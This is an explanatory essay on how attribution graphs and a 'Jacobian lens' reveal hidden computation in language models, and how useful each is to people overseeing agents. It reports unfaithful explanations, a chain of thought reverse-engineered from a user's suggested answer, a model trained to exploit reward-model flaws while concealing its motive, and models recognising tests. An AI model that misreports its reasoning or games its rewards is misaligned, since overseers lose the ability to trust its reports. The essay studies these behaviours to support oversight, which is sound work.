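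A model with these features in place of its neurons behaves somewhat differently from the original. In a test on a small model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original for half of the prompts. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms to remove the difference. They also copy the original model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens to take information from. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but may calculate it differently.

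The *attribution graph* shows how the features influence one another on the way to a single output token. Each feature is a node, and an edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active the first feature is and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose "Texas" has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while "capital" has an activity of 1 and a connection of 2. Their edges are worth 3 and 2, so the "Austin" feature receives 5. If its threshold is 4, it becomes active, but without "Texas" it would not.

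Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A program removes the nodes and edges that contribute least, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a researcher groups related features by hand and draws a simpler diagram of the groups.

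*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a substitute with 30 million features. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promoting "Austin". The graph also had a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step inference.

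The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in the original model, as others had done with the Sokoban agent. When they suppressed the features for "Dallas", the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the features for "Texas" with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". They chose the labels and groups before they saw these results, which reduces the risk that they fitted their explanation to the results. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the changes inside the network.

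### A rhyme chosen before the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the rhyming couplet with a line comparing the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not write most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

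These features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. "Rabbit" promoted the word "like", which sets up a comparison. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led to "habit". Doing so at any other token had no effect, which suggests that the model chose the rhyme at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, when the researchers activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

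This is good evidence of a plan, because the model considered more than one ending and wrote towards the one it had chosen. An overseer who read only the text would have seen no sign of the plan until the last word. However, the plan was for a single word, fewer than ten words ahead. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model did not always plan or because the substitute had no feature for the planned word.

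### An addition done one way and described another

The model also correctly answered 36 + 59 as 95. The graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a memorised result that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anyone can check that this method, which is taught in school, gives the right answer, but the graph contained no sign of it. The explanation therefore justifies the answer but misdescribes how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a separate process.

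The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the example does not show that a chain of thought written beforehand would be false. A second set of examples tests reasoning written before the answer. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the graph. In another example, it was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it could not calculate, and the user mentioned having worked out an answer of 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, it had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

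An overseer who read this chain of thought would find a correct multiplication and a plausible cosine. She could have discovered the problem without a graph by suggesting other answers, because the model changed its cosine to fit each one. The graph also shows how the model did this, by using division to work back from the suggested answer. It does not explain why the model attended to the suggestion, because the method copies the model's attention without tracing what causes it.

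### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those examples capture only a small part of what the model was doing. This estimate is a judgement by the people who built the method, on prompts they selected, so the proportion could be quite different for the long, varied texts that agents produce.

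One success is close to what an overseer would want. Another team had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scores a model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Training also penalised the model for mentioning these flaws, so asking it would not have revealed its motive. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the flaws. The feature was active in each of 100 short exchanges between a user and the model, but in only one of 100 when the same sentences appeared outside a conversation. The model tended to follow a poem with a second poem about writing it. In one example, suppressing a group of such features reduced the probability of this from about 48 to 12 per cent.

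In this case, the researchers knew the model's hidden goal. Without that knowledge, they might not have recognised the feature. Lindsey and colleagues warn that in a safety audit, the method would very likely miss the calculation that matters. They would count an audit that found nothing suspicious as only slight evidence that the model was safe.

### Words the model could say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a quicker way to inspect a model's internal activations, called the *Jacobian lens*. It turns the activations at any point into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, immediately or later.

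The lens is based on how small changes in a layer's activations affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. These effects are averaged over a thousand pieces of text. If h is a layer's activations and J is the table of average effects for that layer, then J × h estimates what those activations will contribute at the final layer. The model's output step turns this estimate into a score for every word. Averaging separates the words the model could output in many situations from those it is about to output in one.

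When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activations for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 questions with one unspoken step, and the answer changed as intended in 70 per cent of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

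The lens also showed planned rhymes. Given a first line ending in "night", the model ended the second with "the coming fight", and "fight" already appeared in the lens at the start of that second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "the morning light" instead. This result, from a different tool and a newer model, supports the earlier finding about "rabbit".

For arithmetic, the lens shows intermediate results, while the graph shows how the model calculates them. When Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. An overseer could check those steps without training. The lens does not show how the model added 4 and 17, which might have involved two parallel calculations like those for 36 + 59.

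Gurnee and colleagues found that these readable activations never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations. They matter most when the model reports something or combines facts in a new way, and much less in routine work. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

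In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but the lens showed numbers only when the researchers asked about the length. The model may therefore be using information even when the lens shows no word for it. A learned habit like the hospital robot's response to the warning board might be the kind of routine processing that the lens leaves out. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

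Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the most active of these representations while the model solved school maths problems. Its performance fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. They suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. This fits METR's view of the chain of thought as a scratchpad and suggests that the lens may be most useful where the written reasoning is short or missing.

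The lens has already revealed some things that a model did not write. In safety tests, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model recognised the situation as a test. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". An overseer would have to treat such words as leads, because the lens might show the same words when a model is only reading about deception.

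A model can also influence what the lens shows. When researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the lens. When they told it to ignore a subject, the subject still appeared more often than when they did not mention it. The models tested could not fully suppress a thought on request, though the researchers had not trained them for this.

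### Using these accounts to oversee an agent

The chain of thought is the only one of these accounts that an overseer can read without special tools when she has to approve an agent's next action. An incriminating sentence in it gives her good reason to stop the agent and investigate, but she learns less from sensible reasoning, because the model could have used a simple fact without mentioning it. When the agent selected route 1, a sentence such as "I'll take the first option" would have shown her that it had not checked the dates. If the agent had instead written a paragraph comparing the routes, that paragraph would have been worth checking against the actual dates, but it would not have proved that the agent based its choice on the comparison.

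An attribution graph takes far longer. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though the checks take more time. Each graph explains one token. Making one graph for each of an agent's 30 actions would take an investigator 30 to 60 hours, and at a success rate of a quarter, she would get a satisfying account of seven or eight of them. Graphs are therefore better suited to investigating a particular failure afterwards. Readings from the lens are quicker to produce and easier to read, but they also require access to the model's internal activations, which a customer who uses an agent over the internet does not normally have.

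Most of the evidence for the graphs is about the model, and comes from changing its features and observing the output. The evidence about whether the graphs help people is Lindsey and colleagues' own experience. They found the raw graphs of little use without an interactive display, which takes some time to learn. They believe the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they did not test this with a blinded comparison.

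Researchers could run a test with overseers using the cosine problem and others like it. Everyone would see the model's answers, only some of which depended on the user's suggestion. One group would get only the chain of thought, another would also get a simplified graph, and a third would get a list of words from the lens. Each person would predict what the model would answer if the user suggested a different number, and the researchers could then run the model to check. Some of the graphs should lack the important mechanism, as most graphs of ordinary prompts might, to show whether people take such a graph as a sign that nothing is wrong.
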